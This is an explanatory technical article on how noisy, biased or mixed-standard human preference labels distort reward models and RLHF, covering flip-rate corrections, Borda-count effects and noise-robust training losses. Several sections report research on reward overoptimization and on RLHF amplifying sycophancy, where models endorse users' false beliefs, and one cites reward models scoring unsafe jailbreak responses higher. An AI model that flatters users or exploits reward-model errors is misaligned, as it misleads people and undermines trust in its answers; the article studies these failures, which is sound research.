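Flips also reduce how much each label reveals about a reward gap. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is high when a small change in the gap would noticeably change the probability of the label. For a clean label, it equals P(1 − P). Flips reduce the slope of the probability by a factor of 1 − 2e, so a noisy label carries this fraction of the information in a clean one:

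$$\frac{(1 - 2e)^2\, P(1 - P)}{Q(1 - Q)}$$

Near a tie, P and Q are both close to 0.5, so the fraction is (1 − 2e)². At a 15% flip rate it is 49%, so a developer needs about two noisy labels to learn as much as from one clean label. The fraction falls to 15% if the true share is 95%, and to 4% if it is 99%. In the 99% case, measuring how much worse a terrible response is would take about 27 times as many labels as it would without flips. These figures assume that the developer knows the flip rate and corrects for it. Otherwise, extra labels only give a more precise estimate of the shrunken gap.

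Chowdhury and colleagues prove a related result for language models trained directly on preference pairs. With a loss that corrects for a known flip rate, their upper bound on the estimation error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 - 2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Keeping the bound constant requires twice as many pairs at a flip rate of 15%, four times as many at 25% and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof covers a simplified class of models, so the multiples are more useful as a guide to how the cost grows than as a budget.

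Under the running example's assumptions, (1 − 2e)² equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement between two raters. Agreement of 74.5% gives 49%, and the 63% agreement in Anthropic's early preference data would give only 26%. The 26% is probably too low, because this calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake.

### Disagreement that the model already expects

Sun and colleagues show that raters who make no mistakes can still disagree as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They assume that each response has a fixed reward, that each rater adds a personal leaning to each reward and picks the response with the higher total, and that the difference between a rater's leanings toward the two responses follows a logistic distribution across raters. The only randomness is in who labels the pair, so the model's probabilities already reflect personal taste, which is not an additional source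 of error.

Agreement of 74.5% can therefore arise without any flips. If 85% of people prefer the same response in every pair, two raters agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, and the correct gap is 1.73. A developer who attributed the disagreement to a 15% flip rate and corrected for it would get P = (0.85 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 1, which implies an infinite gap. This correction counts the same disagreement twice, once as flips and once as variation already built into the model. A true share of 90% with a flip rate of about 6% would also produce the same agreement.

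Uniform label flips and disagreements over close pairs can look alike even in a controlled experiment. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model's scores as the true rewards and drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Of these, 33.6% favored the lower-scoring response. Because the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, most of these reversals would have been on close pairs. Treating them as uniform flips would lead to the mistaken conclusion that each label carried only 11% of the information in a clean one.

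Liu and colleagues observe that differences in taste make it hard to tell whether a rater is trying, although showing raters repeated pairs and pairs with an obvious answer can help. Whether raters' personal preferences should affect the reward depends on the purpose of the label. These preferences may be worth learning if the label is meant to show which tone people like, but they are errors if it is meant to show whether a response breaks a safety policy, even though the Bradley-Terry model can accommodate them.

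### Biases that become part of the reward

Suppose all raters choose as if every 100 extra words added 0.3 to a response's reward. With unlimited labels, the reward model learns the true reward plus 0.3 per 100 words. A response that is 0.5 worse but 200 words longer scores 0.1 higher. The model fits the labels perfectly, and more data makes its estimate of the length bonus more precise without reducing the bonus. A preference for confident answers has the same effect if raters can't check the claims.

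Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze a bias toward agreeing with the user's false beliefs, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

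Random flips can make a shared bias worse. Suppose raters compare one agreeing response with ten correcting ones. They prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time against nine mediocre corrections, but only 2% of the time against one excellent correction. The log-odds of preferring agreement average −0.02, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher. If every label has a 15% chance of being flipped, whichever response the rater preferred, the log-odds shrink far more for the excellent correction than for the mediocre ones. The average rises to +0.09, and the reward model scores agreement higher.

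Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing responses received a higher average reward. This is good evidence that such biases are common in reward models, but weaker evidence that raters caused them. A reward model may also favor an endorsing response because it fails to recognize the correct answer, and the experiment did not examine the labels used to train each model.

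Raters might favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses, as crowd workers did for Anthropic's early data, but they did not test this. A simple test would be to have someone else label the responses, though that person would know less about what the writer meant to ask.

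Reward models could learn other biases in the same way. If strain makes raters prefer comforting responses, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the reward model to learn that preference. Their illustrative shift of 3 percentage points would raise a comforting response's reward by about 0.12 if it would otherwise win half the time.

### One rater's standard, one kind of prompt

With one rater per item, a reward model can learn a difference between raters as if it were a difference between prompts. In the study of three psychiatrists, psychiatrist C wanted an explicit reminder that the model was an AI, while A did not. If C had labeled every conversation about eating disorders and A every conversation about ADHD, a reward model could have learned that the reminder matters for one condition but not the other. More labels divided the same way would only reinforce the error, but having both psychiatrists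 label some of the same conversations would expose it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found such a link between standards and prompts in Anthropic's data. Raters judged helpfulness mostly on ordinary requests and harmlessness mostly on prompts written to provoke harmful behavior. Reward models trained on both sets learned to recognize the type of prompt and apply the matching standard. This was sensible here because harmlessness matters more for dangerous requests, but a reward model could learn an accidental link between a rater and a topic just as easily.

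### Mixed standards and the Borda count

Assigning raters to prompts at random removes the link between raters and prompts, but the reward model must still combine the raters' standards into a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for the information the model lacks, including the rater's identity, criteria and mood. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random, the learned ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others.

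In the following constructed example, raters compare pairs of responses drawn from three answers to a medical question. Six of ten raters judge by usefulness and four by caution. Each rater always picks the response with the higher utility by their own standard, and raters see every pair equally often.

| Response | Utility to the six | Utility to the four | Average utility | Average win rate | Learned reward |
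|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Hedged answer | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Refusal | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 20% | 0 |

The detailed answer has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by six votes to four. The hedged answer still gets the highest learned reward because all ten raters prefer it to the refusal. The model predicts that 58% of raters would choose the hedged answer over the detailed one, but only 40% would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to select the head-to-head winner as a known fault of the Borda count.

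The winner also depends on the refusal being one of the options. If raters had compared only the detailed and hedged answers, the reward model would have learned to prefer the detailed one. A language model generates the responses that raters compare, so how often it refuses can affect how the reward model ranks two answers that aren't refusals. This makes the comparison with voting imperfect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of responses and changes as data collection continues.

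The number of raters per pair can also change which answer wins. If each label is the majority vote of three randomly chosen raters, the detailed answer's average win rate rises to 65% and the hedged answer's falls to 68%, so the hedged answer still wins. With five raters, the detailed answer's rate rises to 68% and the hedged answer's falls to 66%, so the detailed answer wins. Larger panels therefore change the reward itself, because they give more weight to the majority's standard.

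Average utility isn't necessarily a better target than the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count tends to give extreme opinions less weight, which is harmful when a minority has an urgent need but useful when a minority is fanatical. A hedged answer that nobody ranks last may also be a reasonable compromise. The problem is that this compromise results from the loss function rather than from anyone's decision.

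No method of analyzing the comparisons can reliably recover average utility. Suppose an alternative has a utility of 0 to everyone. If a response has a utility of 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the rest, its average is 1. If the utilities are instead 1 and −3, its average is −1. Raters choose the response half of the time in both cases, so the labels are identical. The learned ranking follows average utility when deviations from each response's average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Many slips fit this condition reasonably well, but it fails when a detailed medical answer divides raters and a hedged one does not.

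Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how mixed standards affect safety by training reward models based on Llama 2, now an old model, on Anthropic's data. Before training, they had a language model relabel half of the pairs by the opposite standard (helpfulness instead of harmlessness, or the reverse), so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. They then used the reward models to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the unsafe response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. The relabeling made the conflict between standards sharper than it was in the original data, so the 25.1% shows that mixed standards can lead a reward model to favor unsafe responses, but it doesn't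 estimate how large the effect usually is.

### How optimization amplifies errors

A reward model's errors matter more once a developer starts selecting responses by their scores. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. That response is likely to be better than average, but its score is also likely to be too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a true reward X and an independent error Z, both normally distributed. If both average zero, the expected true reward of a response with score s is

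$$E[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction has the same form as the reliability of a single rating, with the reward model in place of the rater. If X and Z each have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an expected score of 3.55 but an expected true reward of 1.77. The rest of the score is error, because choosing the highest score also selects for responses whose scores are too high.

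In this model, the true reward still rises as n grows, so optimization is wasteful but never harmful. Gao and colleagues, however, found that the true reward rose at first and then fell. They used one reward model to define the true reward and trained smaller ones on its choices. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better within that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In related experiments, their optimized models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

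Gao and colleagues used labels that always matched the source of truth in their experiments, so this kind of failure doesn't require label errors. Using more comparisons reduced it. They acknowledge that their setup leaves out the other source of failure, a mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Shared rater bias is an example of this mismatch.

Shapira and colleagues analyze how optimization amplifies such a bias. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(β × reward gap), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 20% of the original model's responses are comforting, and a bias gives each of them an extra reward of 0.12 but the two groups are otherwise the same. At β = 10, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3 and 45%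 of responses become comforting, so a bias that changed 3 labels in 100 has more than doubled the share of comforting responses. If the original model almost never gave such responses, their share would rise by far fewer percentage points.

Their experiments support the direction of this effect. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made the selected responses more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less sycophantic where it favored correction. The effect of strong optimization can be less predictable because it depends more on the highest-scoring responses than on the average. A few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting responses score higher on average.

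Shrunken reward gaps interfere with the same process. At β = 1, a response that raters would reject 99% of the time should become 99 times less likely relative to the alternative. If 15% of labels are flipped, it becomes only 5.4 times less likely. Raising β to about 2.7 would restore the factor of 99, but it would also exaggerate smaller gaps and amplify every bias the raters share.

Accuracy on held-out pairs only partly reveals these problems. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) compared reward models trained with different shares of flipped labels. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n sampling performance and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Most test pairs contain ordinary responses, while optimization depends on whether the few highest scores are right.

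The amount of preference data limits how much optimization is worthwhile. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K measures how far the language model may move from its original behavior, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. Optimizing further cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

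This result suggests that random noise may do little harm when data is plentiful. If flipping 15% of labels is roughly equivalent to losing half of 300,000 comparisons, the bound falls by only about 3%. This calculation is rough because noise can also affect how closely a real method approaches the bound. In the experiments with 33.6% of labels reversed, the best achievable true reward still grew roughly with the square root of log M, although the fit was slightly looser. Neither the theorem nor the experiments include a shared bias, since the labels depend only on the true rewards and chance.

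Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar overoptimization with these methods. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their original behavior, relied more on simple features such as length.

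## Experiments with noisy preference labels and methods that allow for them

Researchers can measure the harm from label errors by adding errors of a known kind to preference data and comparing the result with training on the original labels. In these experiments, the damage from random errors grows gradually until they affect about a third of the labels, then quickly. Errors that favor one kind of response can do more harm at a rate of 10% than random errors do at 40%. Several training methods allow for noisy labels, but most assume that every pair has a correct answer and that errors don't depend on what the responses are like.

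### Adding errors at a known rate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to reply in conversations. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labeled each pair using scores from a reward model with 11 billion parameters, treated these labels as correct, and then corrupted a chosen share of them.

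They trained the small model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of a response y as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π(y) is the probability of the response under the model in training, π₀(y) is its probability under the original model, and β controls how far training may move from the original. Training then minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss with these rewards, so the language model serves as its own reward model.

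The experiment used three kinds of error. The first flipped every label with the same probability. In the second, labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, so most errors fell on pairs with similar scores. In the third, the researchers imitated an imperfect reward model by adding normally distributed noise to each response's true score and preferring the response with the higher total. They tuned each kind to give error rates from 5% to 50%.

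The outcome was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the large reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the original model's. At error rates below 30%, ten more percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at a 45% error rate, but at 50%, where labels carry no information, it made the model slightly worse.

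For close pairs, the fraction of information that survives flipping is (1 − 2e)², which may explain why the damage accelerates. Going from 10% to 20% flips reduces this fraction from 64% to 36%, a loss of a little under half. Going from 30% to 40% reduces it from 16% to 4%, a loss of three quarters.

The three kinds of error did similar damage at the same error rate, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate matters and the type does not. That conclusion is too broad, because in all three cases only chance and the true scores determine which labels are wrong. The experiment did not cover biases that raters share, such as a preference for long or confident responses.

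The paper is also the source of a widely repeated estimate that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy. Its range for human raters, 19% to 37%, comes from MT-Bench and equals 100% minus that benchmark's agreement rates of 81% and 63%. The range therefore measures how often two people disagree, not how often one rater errs. Under the running example's assumptions, 81% agreement implies that each rater errs on about 11% of pairs. The same conversion does not apply to the 63% rate, because it counts ties as a separate answer.

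### Reversed labels and replaced labels

A more recent experiment appears to show much greater tolerance of errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset whose labels record how much better one response is than another, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They tested the model on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, and measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gave that response the higher reward.

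With half of the labels corrupted, accuracy was still 75.7%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. But the researchers corrupted a label by replacing it with a random draw from the seven levels, of which three favor the same response as before, three favor the other one, and one is a tie. With binary labels, random replacement would reverse half of the labels it touched. The share of reversed labels in the table is a calculation that ignores labels that were originally ties.

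| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 43%, with 14% ties | 53.2% | 48.0% |

The two experiments look alike when noise is measured by the share of labels reversed. Accuracy fell 9 points when about a fifth of the labels were reversed, and the largest drop, 19 points, came when the last quarter of the labels became random. Accuracy on fixed pairs and win rates are different measures, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

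Differences of a few points in this table mean little, since accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs was 61.9% with half of the labels replaced, 72.4% with three quarters replaced and 66.8% with entirely random labels. The steadiness of the safety scores is more striking, and Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that preferences about safety have a clearer signal. This is plausible if one response in most of those pairs is plainly worse, because random flips shrink a wide reward gap without reversing it. They would more easily reverse the order of borderline responses, on which safety raters disagree most.

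The same paper reports that "systematic" errors did almost no harm. The researchers moved labels one level up or down, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they moved every label. But a coin toss decided each direction, so the shifts largely canceled out, whereas a rater's consistent bias would push labels in the same direction every time. The shifts were also too small to reverse a preference, though they could turn a slight one into a tie.

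In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data and the Reddit summaries. Those labels already contained errors. If their original error rate was 15%, as in the running example, the total error rates would be 15%, 29% and 43%. On Anthropic's data, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO beat its starting version on 85.4%, 80.4% and 69.8% of prompts, as judged by GPT-5. The second 20 points of added flips lowered the win rate about twice as much as the first, which again fits the accelerating pattern.

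A smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, did worse. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models and used them to choose the best of 20 responses. With this model and 40% added label flips in Anthropic's data, the chosen response won only 43.9% of comparisons with the starting model's usual output, so selection made the responses worse. Training on very noisy labels therefore doesn't always help, although it did for Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues used the same reward model to create the labels and judge the results, whereas crowd workers labeled Anthropic's data and GPT-5 may have judged by a different standard from theirs.

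### Errors that favor one kind of response

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested systematic label errors. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, with labels flipped either at random or in favor of shorter responses. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the trained model's rewards matched the original labels. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO for noisy data, and GAPO is the paper's own method.

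| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

The damage from flipped preference labels depends on more than the share flipped. With DPO, flipping 20% of the labels at random made almost no difference, but flipping 20% by length removed most of what the model had learned.

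Suppose raters prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers that share to 56%, so longer responses still win most pairs, but by a smaller margin. If the same number of flips all fall on pairs in which the longer response won, the share drops to 40%, and shorter responses win most pairs.

Dr. DPO did better than DPO when labels were flipped at random, but worse when 20% or more were flipped according to length. With 40% flipped by length, it matched the original labels less often than chance. This is probably because such methods discount labels that conflict with the rest of the data. If the wrong labels share a pattern, the model can learn that pattern and the method then discounts the correct labels that conflict with it.

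At each step, GAPO nudges the model in the direction that most reduces the average reward gap in the current batch of pairs. It then gives less weight to pairs whose own gaps shrink a lot, on the assumption that a sound preference should survive a small disturbance. GAPO held up better than Dr. DPO when labels were flipped based on response length, although at a 40% flip rate it only equaled plain DPO.

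The weights are a weak detector of label errors. In a run where 20% of labels were flipped at random, only 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the weights as a precaution, not a test of label quality.

Their results for a larger model also suggest that GAPO's advantage comes more from better training in general than from resistance to noise. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with a reference model's and the win rate is adjusted for length. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered GAPO's win rate from 35.7% to 27.8% and that of SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO's win rate was higher both with and without the flipped labels, but it fell slightly more.

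### Better labels instead of more labels

In ordinary datasets, nobody knows which labels are wrong, but researchers can compare training on the original labels with training on a checked version. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, using public preference data. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their reward model over one trained on a small initial set, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily.

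This result is good evidence that quantity doesn't make up for poor labels, whoever produced them. It isn't evidence about unreliable human raters, because the researchers had set aside all pairs with original human labels for an earlier stage. The labels on the 12 million pairs came from elsewhere, probably mostly from language models.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the same human raters relabeled three comparable sets of pairs, each under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

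| What raters had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with notes on the task and guidelines for that prompt | 72.1 |
| The same, with search engines, language models and other tools under a strict protocol | 74.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before relabeling had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided raters may not be a real improvement. The 3.2-point gain with tools is much larger than that difference. The protocol required raters to search the web when a task involved checking facts, and to have a language model run code to see whether it worked. These tools address mistakes that extra raters would share, such as believing an invented citation. Some of the improvement may have come from the language models that raters consulted, although the protocol forbade relying solely on them.

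Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on pairs that had failed their checks and added these pairs to the training data. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The pairs had failed because people or models preferred the other response, so reversing the labels meant adopting the checkers' preferences. The gain therefore depends on the quality of the checks, and reversing labels on pairs rejected by a less careful process might do harm.

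### Filtering, smoothing and correcting the loss

When relabeling is too expensive, a developer can change how training uses the labels. The simplest option is to drop doubtful pairs. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose true scores were far enough apart for the Bradley-Terry model to predict the winner with high confidence. At a threshold of 80%, this discarded more than half of the data and still improved the results when errors fell mostly on close pairs. It didn't help against uniform flips, which are equally common on wide and narrow gaps. The filter also relied on the true reward model, which a developer doesn't have. In their experiments, holding the model closer to its original behavior, or making training less sensitive in other standard ways, generally didn't help and sometimes hurt.

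Label smoothing keeps every pair but treats each label as slightly doubtful. If L(label) is the loss for the recorded label and L(reversed) is the loss for the opposite one, the smoothed loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) + \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})$$

With ε = 0.15, the best gap for a pair on which everyone agrees is 1.73 instead of infinity. This limit is useful when each pair has only one label, because a large model could otherwise memorize the label and keep widening the gap. But smoothing does not undo flips. A 15% flip rate already limits the gap to 1.73, and adding smoothing with ε = 0.15 reduces it to 1.07.

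To undo the flips on average, the second term needs a minus sign. Chowdhury and colleagues, whose model of preference noise underlies the earlier calculations, use this loss for DPO:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label}) - e\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2e}$$

To see why it works, write L_c for the loss on the correct label and L_w for the loss on the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e, so the numerator averages

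$$(1-e)\left[(1-e)L_c - eL_w\right] + e\left[(1-e)L_w - eL_c\right] = (1-2e)\,L_c$$

The terms in L_w cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves exactly the loss on correct labels. The correction assumes the flip rate is known and the same for every pair. It also assumes the flips are mistakes; correcting for differences in taste would exaggerate the gaps.

The correction increases the variance of the training signal. Each label pushes the reward gap up or down, and the correction multiplies the difference between the two pushes by 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. The variance therefore doubles at a flip rate of 15% and rises 25-fold at 40%. The push also fades to zero under the ordinary loss as the model becomes confident in a label, whereas under the corrected loss it never falls below e/(1 − 2e). This minimum is 0.21 in the running example, compared with the push of 0.5 that the ordinary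 loss applies when the model is undecided. Opposing labels on the same or similar pairs balance the remaining push. With one label per pair, a model that can memorize its data will keep widening every gap without limit, including gaps that favor the worse response.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting the model's prediction instead. If σ is the model's probability that an error-free rater would make the recorded choice, the probability of seeing that label after flips is (1 − e)σ + e(1 − σ). Apart from a constant, their loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

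$$-\log\left[(1-e)\,\sigma + e\,(1-\sigma)\right]$$

A label that strongly contradicts the model now has little influence, because a flipped label is the more likely explanation. Suppose the model's reward for the recorded choice is 4 lower than for the alternative. The gradient with respect to that difference has magnitude 0.98 under the ordinary loss, but only 0.08 under this loss with a flip rate of 15%. This protects an accurate model from wrong labels, but it also means that a model that is confidently wrong learns slowly from correct ones.

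The table gives win rates averaged over the two datasets and the three rates of added flips. For reward models, the win rates are for the best of 20 responses.

| Loss | Reward model, Llama 3B | Reward model, Qwen 1.7B | DPO, Llama 3B | DPO, Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.5% | 63.9% | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| Label smoothing | 75.7% | 65.0% | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| Corrected loss | 75.7% | 65.9% | 84.7% | 74.5% |
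| Corrected prediction | 79.4% | 70.1% | 85.9% | 79.4% |

Label smoothing had almost no effect. The corrected loss hardly changed the reward models but improved DPO by 13 and 9 points. Noise correction is probably not the whole reason for that improvement, because IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss instead of a logistic one, averaged 81.8% and 72.0% without estimating flips. Plain DPO may have been a weak baseline in these experiments. The added flips were also uniform, which is the kind of error the correction assumes.

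The corrected loss has done less well elsewhere. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on data with no added label flips. With a Mistral model, the corrected loss scored 28.1% on AlpacaEval 2, against 28.5% for ordinary DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the scores were 37.3% and 40.8%.

Since the flip rate of a real dataset is unknown, Wang and colleagues emphasize that their loss tolerates an estimate that is too high. But their proof assumes that without errors everyone would choose the same response in each pair. If 80% of people prefer one response and the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two responses' rewards is infinite. With an assumed rate of 40%, this happens for every split more lopsided than 60 to 40. The model would still rank each pair correctly, but it would no longer distinguish a mild majority preference from near-unanimity.

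### Estimating each rater's reliability

A single flip rate does not distinguish careful raters from careless ones. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the correct labels. Their method, an application of the expectation-maximization algorithm, repeats two steps until the estimates settle. It uses the current estimates of the raters' error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is for every item. It then re-estimates each rater's error rates by counting how often that rater's labels match the probable answers.

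The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first picks response A and the others pick B, and A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this method to preference pairs. They estimate how likely each rater is to answer A, B or tie given each possible true answer, which can capture habits, such as calling a tie to avoid a decision, as well as accuracy. They then train on the most probable answer, drop probable ties, and give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild, since a divided pair never gets less than half the weight of a unanimous one. With the formula's scaling constant set to 1, a three-to-two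 vote among equally reliable raters gets 58% of the weight of a five-to-nothing vote.

All of this requires several raters per pair. With one label per pair, no rater ever contradicts another, and the data contains nothing from which to estimate reliability. Cao and colleagues get around this by using the language model in training as the second opinion. If rater k has reliability η_k and the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, the probability that the label is correct is

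$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

Training then counts the label as a fraction w of a vote for the response the rater chose and 1 − w of a vote for the other response. The rater's new reliability is the average w of their labels, updated gradually during training. If a rater with a reliability of 0.85 picks a response that the model gives a 5% chance, w is 0.23, so the label counts mostly as a vote for the response the rater rejected.

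In one low-confidence case, the prompt asked for a single number classifying a text about a film. Both responses began with the right number, but the label favored the one that then invented and answered more questions. The method gave this label a 4% chance of being correct, which seems fair.

Cao and colleagues tested their method on MultiPref, a preference dataset that identifies its 227 raters. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral 7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama 3 8B. Knowing who the raters were may have contributed little to these gains, because the method also beat DPO by 7.0 and 3.3 points on other data without rater identities, where it estimated one reliability for the whole dataset. Running the method on MultiPref with a single shared reliability would show how much of the gain comes from distinguishing between raters and how much from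 discounting surprising labels.

Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers each rater's true reliability if it has unlimited data and the model's predicted preferences already match the true ones. In a test with a small model, the estimates stayed close to the true values as the researchers added more noise to one simulated rater's labels. The method can fail in several ways with real raters.

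One difficulty is that raters often give too few labels to estimate their reliability. Even if the correct answers were known, an estimate based on 20 labels from a rater who is right 85% of the time would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 500 labels. Crowd workers who label a handful of pairs each would get scores that mostly reflect luck. Estimating a full table of a rater's labeling habits takes even more data than estimating a single reliability score.

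Shared bias is more dangerous because these methods define reliability as agreement with the other raters or with a model that learned from them. Suppose most raters prefer responses that confirm a user's false belief. The model learns that preference, so a rater who checks the facts appears unreliable. The method then counts that rater's correct labels partly in favor of the false answers.

The method treats a consistent minority the same way. Suppose a fifth of raters prefer caution in medical answers, their standard conflicts with the majority's on 40% of pairs, and no rater makes a slip. The method could estimate these raters' reliability at about 0.6. If the model gives the cautious response a 20% chance on a contested pair, w is 0.27, so a minority rater's deliberate choice of that response counts mainly as a vote against it. In the study of three psychiatrists, the method would probably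 have given psychiatrist C a low reliability too, because of C's strict view of disclaimers.

On MultiPref, most raters ended up with a reliability close to 1, and a smaller group had much lower values. This pattern held with both models and with different starting assumptions. Cao and colleagues describe the low-scoring group as noisy, but its members may simply have had different standards. Repeated items could help distinguish between these explanations. The improvement on AlpacaEval 2 held up when Cao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different language model as the judge, but it does not show which explanation is right. Both judges may favor the majority's standard, in which case suppressing a minority's standard could have raised the score.

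### Predicting the spread of opinion

A model can also learn how divided people are instead of estimating one correct answer. This first requires keeping the individual labels. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. A reward model trained on all of their labels learns a reward gap of 0.41 between the two. If five raters label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority vote, A wins 68% of the time and the gap grows to 0.77. With panels of 101 raters, it would be about 3.9. A model trained on majority labels therefore learns that A is far better, even though a large minority of raters disagrees.

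Labels that record the strength of a preference carry extra information even when each pair has one rater. Afsharrad and colleagues divide the range of reward gaps into seven intervals, one for each level of their preference scale, and learn the boundaries from the data. Their reward model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a model trained only on which response won. The average reward gap in the misjudged pairs also fell from 3.83 to 0.50, but this comparison is less meaningful because the two models may use different reward scales. On 448 held-out pairs, their method predicted the exact preference level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time.

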